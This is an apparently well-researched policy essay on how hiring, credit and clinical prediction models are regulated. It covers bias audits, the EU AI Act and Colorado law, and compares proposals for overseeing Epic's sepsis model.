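If a résumé screener passes 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers, so software that chose candidates at random would score close to 1 for every group.

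An auditor can combine data from several employers that use the same product, so one audit may serve many of a vendor's customers. This is cheap, but a pooled impact ratio of 0.95 could hide a ratio of 0.70 at one company whose applicants are different. The law makes the employer responsible, even though the vendor usually has the data.

Few employers seem to have posted anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the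 interview, and publish nothing. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from ignoring the law, which is why the researchers call it null compliance.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the department. Complaints are also a poor way to find violations, because an applicant who received no notice has no reason to complain.

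General discrimination law has more force. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans hiring practices, including the use of a vendor's algorithm, that disproportionately exclude a protected group unless the employer can justify them as job-related. A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to process applications, may extend liability to vendors. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the plaintiff, Derek Mobley, to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies discriminating, and neither ruling decided whether it had. The case could give applicants access to internal data that Local Law 144 does not make public.

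### Credit scores and existing law

Lending has the oldest rules for narrow models, and they apply equally to a 20-line scorecard and a large neural network. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination by race, sex, age and several other traits. A lender that rejects an applicant must generally respond within 30 days and give the specific main reasons, or explain how to get them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to see the score, learn the key factors behind it and dispute errors in the report.

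A lender can easily give reasons for a refusal when it uses a points-based score. If an applicant loses 40 points for high card balances, 25 for a missed payment and 5 for a short credit history, the lender reports the balances and the missed payment. Boosted trees have no such list of points, so the lender has to estimate how much each input contributed. A common method adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. When two inputs carry similar information, such as total debt and card balances, different methods divide the effect between them differently, so two honest lenders could give different reasons for the same refusal. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that lenders must give specific reasons however complex their algorithms are.

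Regulation B, which implements the 1974 act, also contains something close to a local validation requirement. A lender may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only in a scoring system that its developer validated with accepted statistical methods and that is periodically revalidated. A lender that buys its system from another company must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. Lenders can avoid the requirement by leaving age out of their models. No comparable federal rule requires hospitals to test version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which also uses age.

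A model can also discriminate without using a protected trait. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, and that the company had not tested the model for such effects. The model was Earnest's own, but the same legal theory would apply to one bought from a vendor.

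Upstart, which supplies a lending model to banks, agreed to an outside review by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. The reviewers found lower approval rates for Black applicants and proposed a version with a smaller gap. Upstart thought the alternative would lose too much accuracy, and the review ended in 2024 without agreement. In a contested case, a court would have to settle the same dispute, because a lender can defend a disparity as a business necessity unless a less discriminatory model would serve its needs as well.

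Federal agencies are now retreating from such cases. An April 2025 executive order directed them to give low priority to claims based on unequal effects rather than intent, and the CFPB has since taken steps to remove those claims from Regulation B. The order does not stop private lawsuits or state enforcement, so how well people are protected increasingly depends on where they live.

### The EU's high-risk rules

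In December 2023, before the AI Act applied, the EU's highest court ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score that lenders "draw strongly" on. Data-protection law restricts such decisions, so SCHUFA could not leave responsibility for them entirely to lenders.

The AI Act's high-risk rules are separate from its rules for general-purpose models and apply to two groups of systems. The first is AI in products that need outside safety checks under other EU laws, including many medical devices. The second is AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, which include selecting job applicants, evaluating workers, assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who qualifies for public benefits and health services. A system in the second group may be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory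 task and does not materially influence the decision. Systems that profile individuals cannot be exempt, so a model that predicts whether a particular applicant will repay a loan is covered.

The Act may not cover the simplest models. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some basic statistical methods. A lender could therefore argue that its plain regression scorecard isn't an AI system.

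Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check that their data are suitable and representative, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and state each system's accuracy in its instructions. Once a system is on sale, they must monitor it and report serious incidents. Buyers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell affected individuals about its use. Lenders, life and health insurers, and public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

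The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy, and for hiring and credit tools the provider certifies its own compliance. This is much less demanding than FDA review, but it gives buyers and regulators documents that American employers and lenders may never see.

These duties were due to apply to the Annex III uses on August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 (August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products). Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities must comply by a fixed deadline. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell their products before the rules begin and avoid significant design changes afterward.

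### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's original 2024 act was the closest American equivalent. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and most users would have had to run a risk-management program and assess each system's impact every year. The legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026 and then repealed it in May, so it never took effect.

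The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision. Developers must give their customers information about the technology's uses and limits. Businesses that use it must notify people, explain its role after an adverse decision, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review.

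Correction and human review help a borrower whose own record is wrong, but they will not uncover a model that underrates all self-employed applicants. Testing the model across many applicants would, but the new law does not require it. Colorado does require such testing in part of the insurance market, under a separate 2021 law against unfair discrimination in insurers' use of outside data and algorithms.

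### Federal attempts to override state laws

In the December 2025 executive order that singled out Colorado, the president directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal regulation. The New York, Illinois and Colorado laws are all still scheduled to take effect in the new year.

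In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Most of the public argument was about whether 50 sets of rules would slow down companies building advanced AI. But the House text also covered "automated decision systems", which it defined, much as New York City's Local Law 144 does, as computational processes that produce a score, classification or recommendation. The moratorium would have blocked enforcement of many rules on hiring and credit software, with exceptions for laws that treat AI the same as other technology. It would probably have blocked laws requiring bias audits of algorithms but left general bans on discrimination in force.

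The effect of any future federal override on narrow models therefore depends on its wording. If Congress replaced state frontier laws with a national standard, frontier developers would still have rules to follow. But if the bill also blocked state laws on automated decisions, employers and lenders would be left with federal statutes from the 1960s and 1970s, which the agencies now enforce less broadly than they used to.

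## Rules that could reach narrow vendor models

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model is a useful test for any proposed rule because outsiders could have found its weaknesses years before most hospitals heard about them. Bennett's team reported late alerts at UCHealth in 2019, and the better-known 2021 Michigan audit used records from 2018 and 2019. A rule does well if it would have made those weaknesses public before 2021.

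Any rule that let Epic choose the definition of sepsis would probably have produced reassuring figures, because Version 1 scored much better under Epic's own definition than under Michigan's stricter one.

No single agency can write such a rule for hospitals. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review, reports that the FDA, ONC, Medicare and the civil rights laws each cover part of hospital AI, and that no body coordinates them. The proposals differ mainly in whom they would make responsible.

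### FDA enforcement against uncleared predictors

The FDA already considers sepsis alerts to be devices, so it would not need a new law to require Epic and other vendors of high-risk predictors to apply for clearance. But it published that view only in September 2022. To expose version 1 in time, it would have had to apply the 2016 statute to sepsis alerts from the start. Zhang and colleagues point out that the agency put another sepsis-detection product, AWARE, in its moderate-risk class while Epic's model went without clearance.

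Whether a review would have found the problem depends on the test data. Epic's own results would have looked acceptable, but a study like Prenosis's, in which physicians judged cases at hospitals that had supplied no training data, would probably have shown much lower accuracy. The public might still not have learned of it, since most of the FDA's summaries for AI devices omit sensitivity. The public would learn more from a review today, because the FDA's 2024 order requires sepsis software to list its validation results on the label.

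The vendor would pay for the study and bear the delay, which lasted more than a year for Bayesian Health. Enforcement would still not cover software that Congress exempted, tools that the FDA has chosen not to regulate, or any decline in accuracy that the maker fails to report.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, says the threat of being classified as a medical device already leads developers to weaken clinical software by removing time-sensitive alerts and exact probabilities to avoid FDA regulation. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, warned in an article for the American Enterprise Institute that device classification could keep advanced tools out of electronic health records altogether. The law firm ArentFox Schiff says in *Beyond the Algorithm* that FDA rules covering a product's whole life favor vendors with regulatory experience and could concentrate the market.

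Uneven enforcement makes these costs worse. A start-up that removes its alert to avoid review competes with a health record vendor that kept its alert and was not reviewed. UC San Diego told the White House that researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than health record vendors for equivalent models. The FDA could avoid a sudden shutdown by setting a deadline for applications and letting hospitals keep using the software until it decides.

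The FDA, however, is currently moving toward lighter regulation. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) describes the agency's January guidance as a relaxation of key device requirements.

### Registration and performance reports

Lawmakers could require vendors to register each model, list its versions and customers, and regularly publish results from the hospitals that use it. These results would have to be routine statistics. A system that relies on people reporting problems, like the FDA's adverse-event database, works poorly when a model fails to raise an alert, because nobody sees anything go wrong.

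This proposal would probably have exposed version 1's poor performance more reliably than any of the others. The Michigan audit included about 2,550 stays with sepsis, enough to measure a sensitivity of 33% to within about two percentage points. A small hospital with 60 cases would have had a margin of error of about 12 points, too wide to detect a gradual decline but narrow enough to show that the model missed more than half of cases. A duty that began in 2018 could have produced these figures by early 2020 if every hospital had used the same definition of sepsis and counted only alerts that came before clinicians acted.

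A spot check might have been enough to reveal version 1's poor sensitivity. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that the law professor Nicholson Price suggests having experts audit random samples once a product is on the market. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, 1,000 randomly chosen stays would include about 66 cases, and version 1 would have flagged about 22 of them. Its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 45%, which is poor even at the top of that range. At 15 minutes a chart, one physician could review all 1,000 in 250 hours, and software could first set aside patients with no sign of infection.

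The hospital would have to supply data, but the vendor could pay for the analysis and pool results across its customers. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes limiting such checks to devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously hurt patients, so that harmless variation does not create compliance costs. That limit is sensible, but the proposal covers only FDA-regulated devices, so it would not have covered version 1 unless the FDA had first enforced its rules against Epic.

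Supporters of lighter review before sale favor monitoring afterward. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues that a study before launch tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics sells regulatory services to such companies. The history of version 1 shows the danger of relying on voluntary monitoring, since hospitals used the model for years before a large outside audit appeared. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) says the FDA has itself been reluctant to accept weaker evidence before sale in return for later data.

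In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025). Lenz thinks some of the monitoring ideas the agency has since suggested for generative devices may require new legal authority.

Accuracy reports would not show whether patients did better, and would usually leave out septic patients whom nobody treated. Vendors or hospitals could also make the false-alarm figures look better by raising the alert threshold. Regulators could prevent this by requiring results at several fixed sensitivity levels and at each hospital's own threshold.

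### Regulating the hospital

Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that regulators approve organizations instead of individual decision support tools. A hospital and its supplier would have to show that they could manage data, test models and monitor them after launch. The hospital would also have to train staff, involve them in choosing tools, and let outsiders examine summaries of its data, accuracy tests, safety incidents and near misses. Once approved, the partnership could deploy many models without a separate review of each. The proposal responds to the concern that regulators may not be able to keep up with the number of models inside health records.

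A rule requiring hospitals to test the model locally would have exposed the problems with version 1 at some of them. UCHealth and Michigan ran such tests without being required to, and compulsory disclosure might have made more results public sooner. Hospitals that do not test are harder to handle, because a strict regulator would stop them from running the model, while a lenient one might accept good documents instead. Nearly all hospitals that use predictive AI already name someone accountable for evaluating it, but fewer have tested most of their models for accuracy.

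Hospitals would bear most of the cost, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the approach could shut out less digitally advanced ones. They suggest that hospitals pool data and expertise. The American Hospital Association's objection, that hospitals have trouble finding flaws in systems they cannot see into, is harder to answer. Requiring a responsive supplier would help, but a hospital that found a flaw in version 1 still could not have corrected the coefficients. Regulating hospitals is also outside the FDA's traditional role. Medicare might be better placed to do it, because it already sets conditions for the hospitals it pays.

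### Independent testing laboratories

A laboratory could hold records from several hospitals and run each vendor's model on them before sale. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model would have suited this well because Epic used the same coefficients everywhere. A laboratory that chose its own definition of sepsis could have found the model's low accuracy in 2018, but only if Epic had been required to submit the model and the laboratory had been free to publish.

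The method suits version 2 less well. Hospitals can retrain it, so a laboratory might test a copy that few hospitals use. Stored records also cannot show how nurses respond to alerts, or how accurate the model is when staff enter blood pressure readings late.

Obermeyer (2025), a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told a House committee that the FDA should test models' predictions on representative data that their developers have not seen. He thinks this would help new companies compete. He co-founded a company that assembles health data, so he could benefit from the policy. But his argument applies well to version 1, because unseen data would have revealed its main weakness.

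The main political objection concerns the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of hospitals and technology companies that has promoted testing laboratories. *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accuses the Biden administration of outsourcing regulation to CHAI and giving large companies the power to stifle start-ups. Incumbents could abuse a laboratory that they paid for or ran. The rules on auditors' independence in Illinois's frontier law offer one remedy. Somebody would have to enforce such rules, however, and Troy Tazbaz, an FDA official, told the trade publication Pink Sheet that the agency has no authority over the laboratories (*AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*).

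CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, now says the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) reports that Anderson is interested in state sandboxes, programs that let companies test products under state supervision. Sandboxes could produce useful evidence, but vendors with weak products are likely to stay away if joining is voluntary.

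### A separate framework for academic medical centers

Gottlieb's 2026 proposal covers models that academic medical centers build and use themselves. He wants Congress to write specific rules for these models instead of regulating them like commercial devices or leaving them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts interviewed for the article support the plan.

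The framework would not have exposed version 1, because Epic built and sold the model. It is meant for cases such as a university hospital that wants to replace a vendor's poor predictor with its own. The hospital would know which rules applied, and might end up with a better model.

The line between developing a model and retraining one could be hard to draw. Mass General Brigham retrained version 2 on its own patients, but Epic set the structure and inputs. If retraining counted as development, a vendor could use its academic customers to avoid device rules. Congress could prevent this by covering only models that the hospital designed and does not sell. Even then, the benefit would go mainly to patients of hospitals with their own data scientists, and those hospitals are already the best at checking what they buy.

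### Liability for vendors

If vendors had to compensate patients harmed by their models, they would have a financial reason to test more carefully. The American Medical Association has published a framework for clinical AI liability that calls for clear accountability. The Association of American Medical Colleges lists liability among the barriers that keep hospitals from adopting AI, so moving some of the risk to vendors might also increase adoption.

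Lawsuits would probably not have exposed version 1 before 2021, because patients did not know that it had failed to flag them. Proving the harm would also have been hard. Suppose that 13% of sepsis patients die, that the model's failure delays treatment by three hours, and that each hour raises mortality by 4%. The risk of death becomes:

13% × 1.04³ ≈ 14.6%

The delay accounts for 1.6 of those 14.6 percentage points, so there is only about an 11% chance that it caused any particular death. American courts generally require proof that the fault more likely than not caused the injury, so a model could cause 100 deaths in this way without any lawsuit succeeding, though some states let families claim for a lost chance of survival.

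Vendors argue that trained clinicians should catch the software's mistakes. Price responds that oversight should plan for clinicians' limits instead of assuming they perform perfectly, and he wants developers to test their models with minimal help from clinicians. His argument fits sepsis models well, since a nurse cannot review an alert that the model fails to issue.

Liability could also discourage honest reporting, because opponents in court could use any poor results a vendor published as evidence against it. A legislature could reduce this problem by giving some legal protection to vendors that report accurate results on time.

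### What the FDA's two measures would do for predictors

All these proposals need a way to decide which models deserve the most attention. On August 18, 2026, the FDA suggested one for devices that use generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance, and the FDA says the paper does not address whether the ideas fit the agency's existing legal powers.

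The FDA would rank a function by how independently it acts and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The scale for independence has four levels:

- information that does not direct anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score;
- information that directs an action, such as urging a patient to seek emergency care;
- action under a clinician's supervision;
- action without supervision.

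Severity runs from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The agency counts harm from too much caution as well as too little, such as sending everyone to the emergency room, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

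Nothing in these measures requires the model to be generative. Lenz notes that they resemble the standard method of risk analysis for medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. They also match the two errors of a sepsis predictor, missed cases and false alarms. Here is roughly where some narrow models would fall, including some outside medicine that the FDA does not regulate:

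| Model | Independence | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term heart-risk score | Does not direct | Serious, but usually slow |
| Sepsis score in a column | Does not direct | Severe |
| Sepsis alert that prompts a nurse to act | Directs an action | Severe |
| Flag for possible opioid addiction | Between the two | Serious: a patient may be refused pain relief |
| Software that recommends denying a Medicare request, with a clinician's approval | Acts under supervision | Varies with the procedure |
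| Credit model that rejects applicants automatically | Acts without supervision | Financial, sometimes serious |

For predictors, severity is more useful than independence. It would put the opioid flag well above its place under the January guidance, which is mainly about urgency. Independence is harder to judge because the same sepsis score could fall at two levels depending on how a hospital displays it. Regulators could handle this by classifying a tool according to the most directive use that its vendor promotes or supports. They should also be wary of rules that apply only to the highest levels of independence. Bergman, writing for Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight that would certify autonomous clinical AI and charge developers fees. A sepsis alert that leaves the decision to a nurse would apparently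 not need certification.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two measures in principle but says that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either one. It also worries that sharp lines between categories would lead companies to design around them instead of reducing risk. The Reason Foundation's account of developers removing alerts suggests that this already happens. The Chamber wants objective criteria, worked examples and requirements that rise gradually with risk. These would help with predictors too.

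Neither measure accounts for accuracy or for how many people a model scores. Versions 1 and 2 of Epic's model would rank the same, although version 2 is much better at identifying septic patients. A regulator can therefore use the ranking to decide how much evidence to demand, but not to judge whether a model is good or which vendor to inspect first. The ranking also applies only after a function counts as a device, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency leaves open the question of when a function does.

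### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Would it have exposed version 1 before 2021? | Who would pay first | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA enforcement | Probably, with independent test sites and early action | Vendor | Exempt tools; models outside medicine |
| Registration and reports | Very likely | Vendor, with data from hospitals | Untreated sepsis; effects on patients |
| Regulating hospitals | At well-staffed hospitals | Hospital | Flaws that only the vendor can fix |
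| Testing laboratories | Yes, if compulsory and public | Vendor | Retrained copies; staff responses |
| Academic framework | No | Academic hospitals | Models that vendors build |
| Vendor liability | Unlikely | Vendor, then its customers | Harm that nobody notices or can prove |

Public reporting and enforcement would work better together than either would alone. Epic rebuilt its sepsis model after the Michigan audit, but many hospitals kept using version 1 for years. Public reports can put pressure on a vendor, but someone also needs the power to make hospitals stop using a bad version. Of the bodies discussed here, the FDA comes closest to having that power for sepsis alerts.

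### Studies that would help to choose

Regulators could test a reporting duty by phasing it in over two years, drawing lots to decide which hospitals start in each half-year and comparing them with those still waiting. Researchers would track treatment times and deaths among all sepsis patients, including those the model never flagged, and record whether hospitals changed alert thresholds, upgraded their models or switched them off.

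Such a study would need about 17,000 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 13% to 12%. A hospital with 6,000 stays a year, 3% of them with sepsis, has 180 cases, so each group would need about 95 such hospitals for a year. The number would be higher still because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Hospitals still waiting could also learn from the first published reports and change their practice early, which would make the duty look less effective than it is. If hospitals ignored the reports, the case for FDA enforcement would be stronger.

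To choose between laboratory and local testing, researchers could have a laboratory estimate the accuracy of ten predictive models, then compare its estimates with results from 20 hospitals a year later. Small hospitals could reasonably rely on the laboratory if it ranked the models correctly, but local testing would be worth its cost if the rankings changed from one hospital to the next.

Zhang and colleagues' proposal needs evidence that hospitals with good procedures notice failures. A regulator could give volunteer hospitals a predictor with a deliberate fault, such as a laboratory result that stops reaching the model, and run it silently so no patient is at risk. The share of hospitals that found the fault within three months would be a much better measure than their paperwork. To study liability, researchers could search closed malpractice claims for sepsis cases in which an alert failed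 to appear, and count how often the family or its lawyers knew the software existed.
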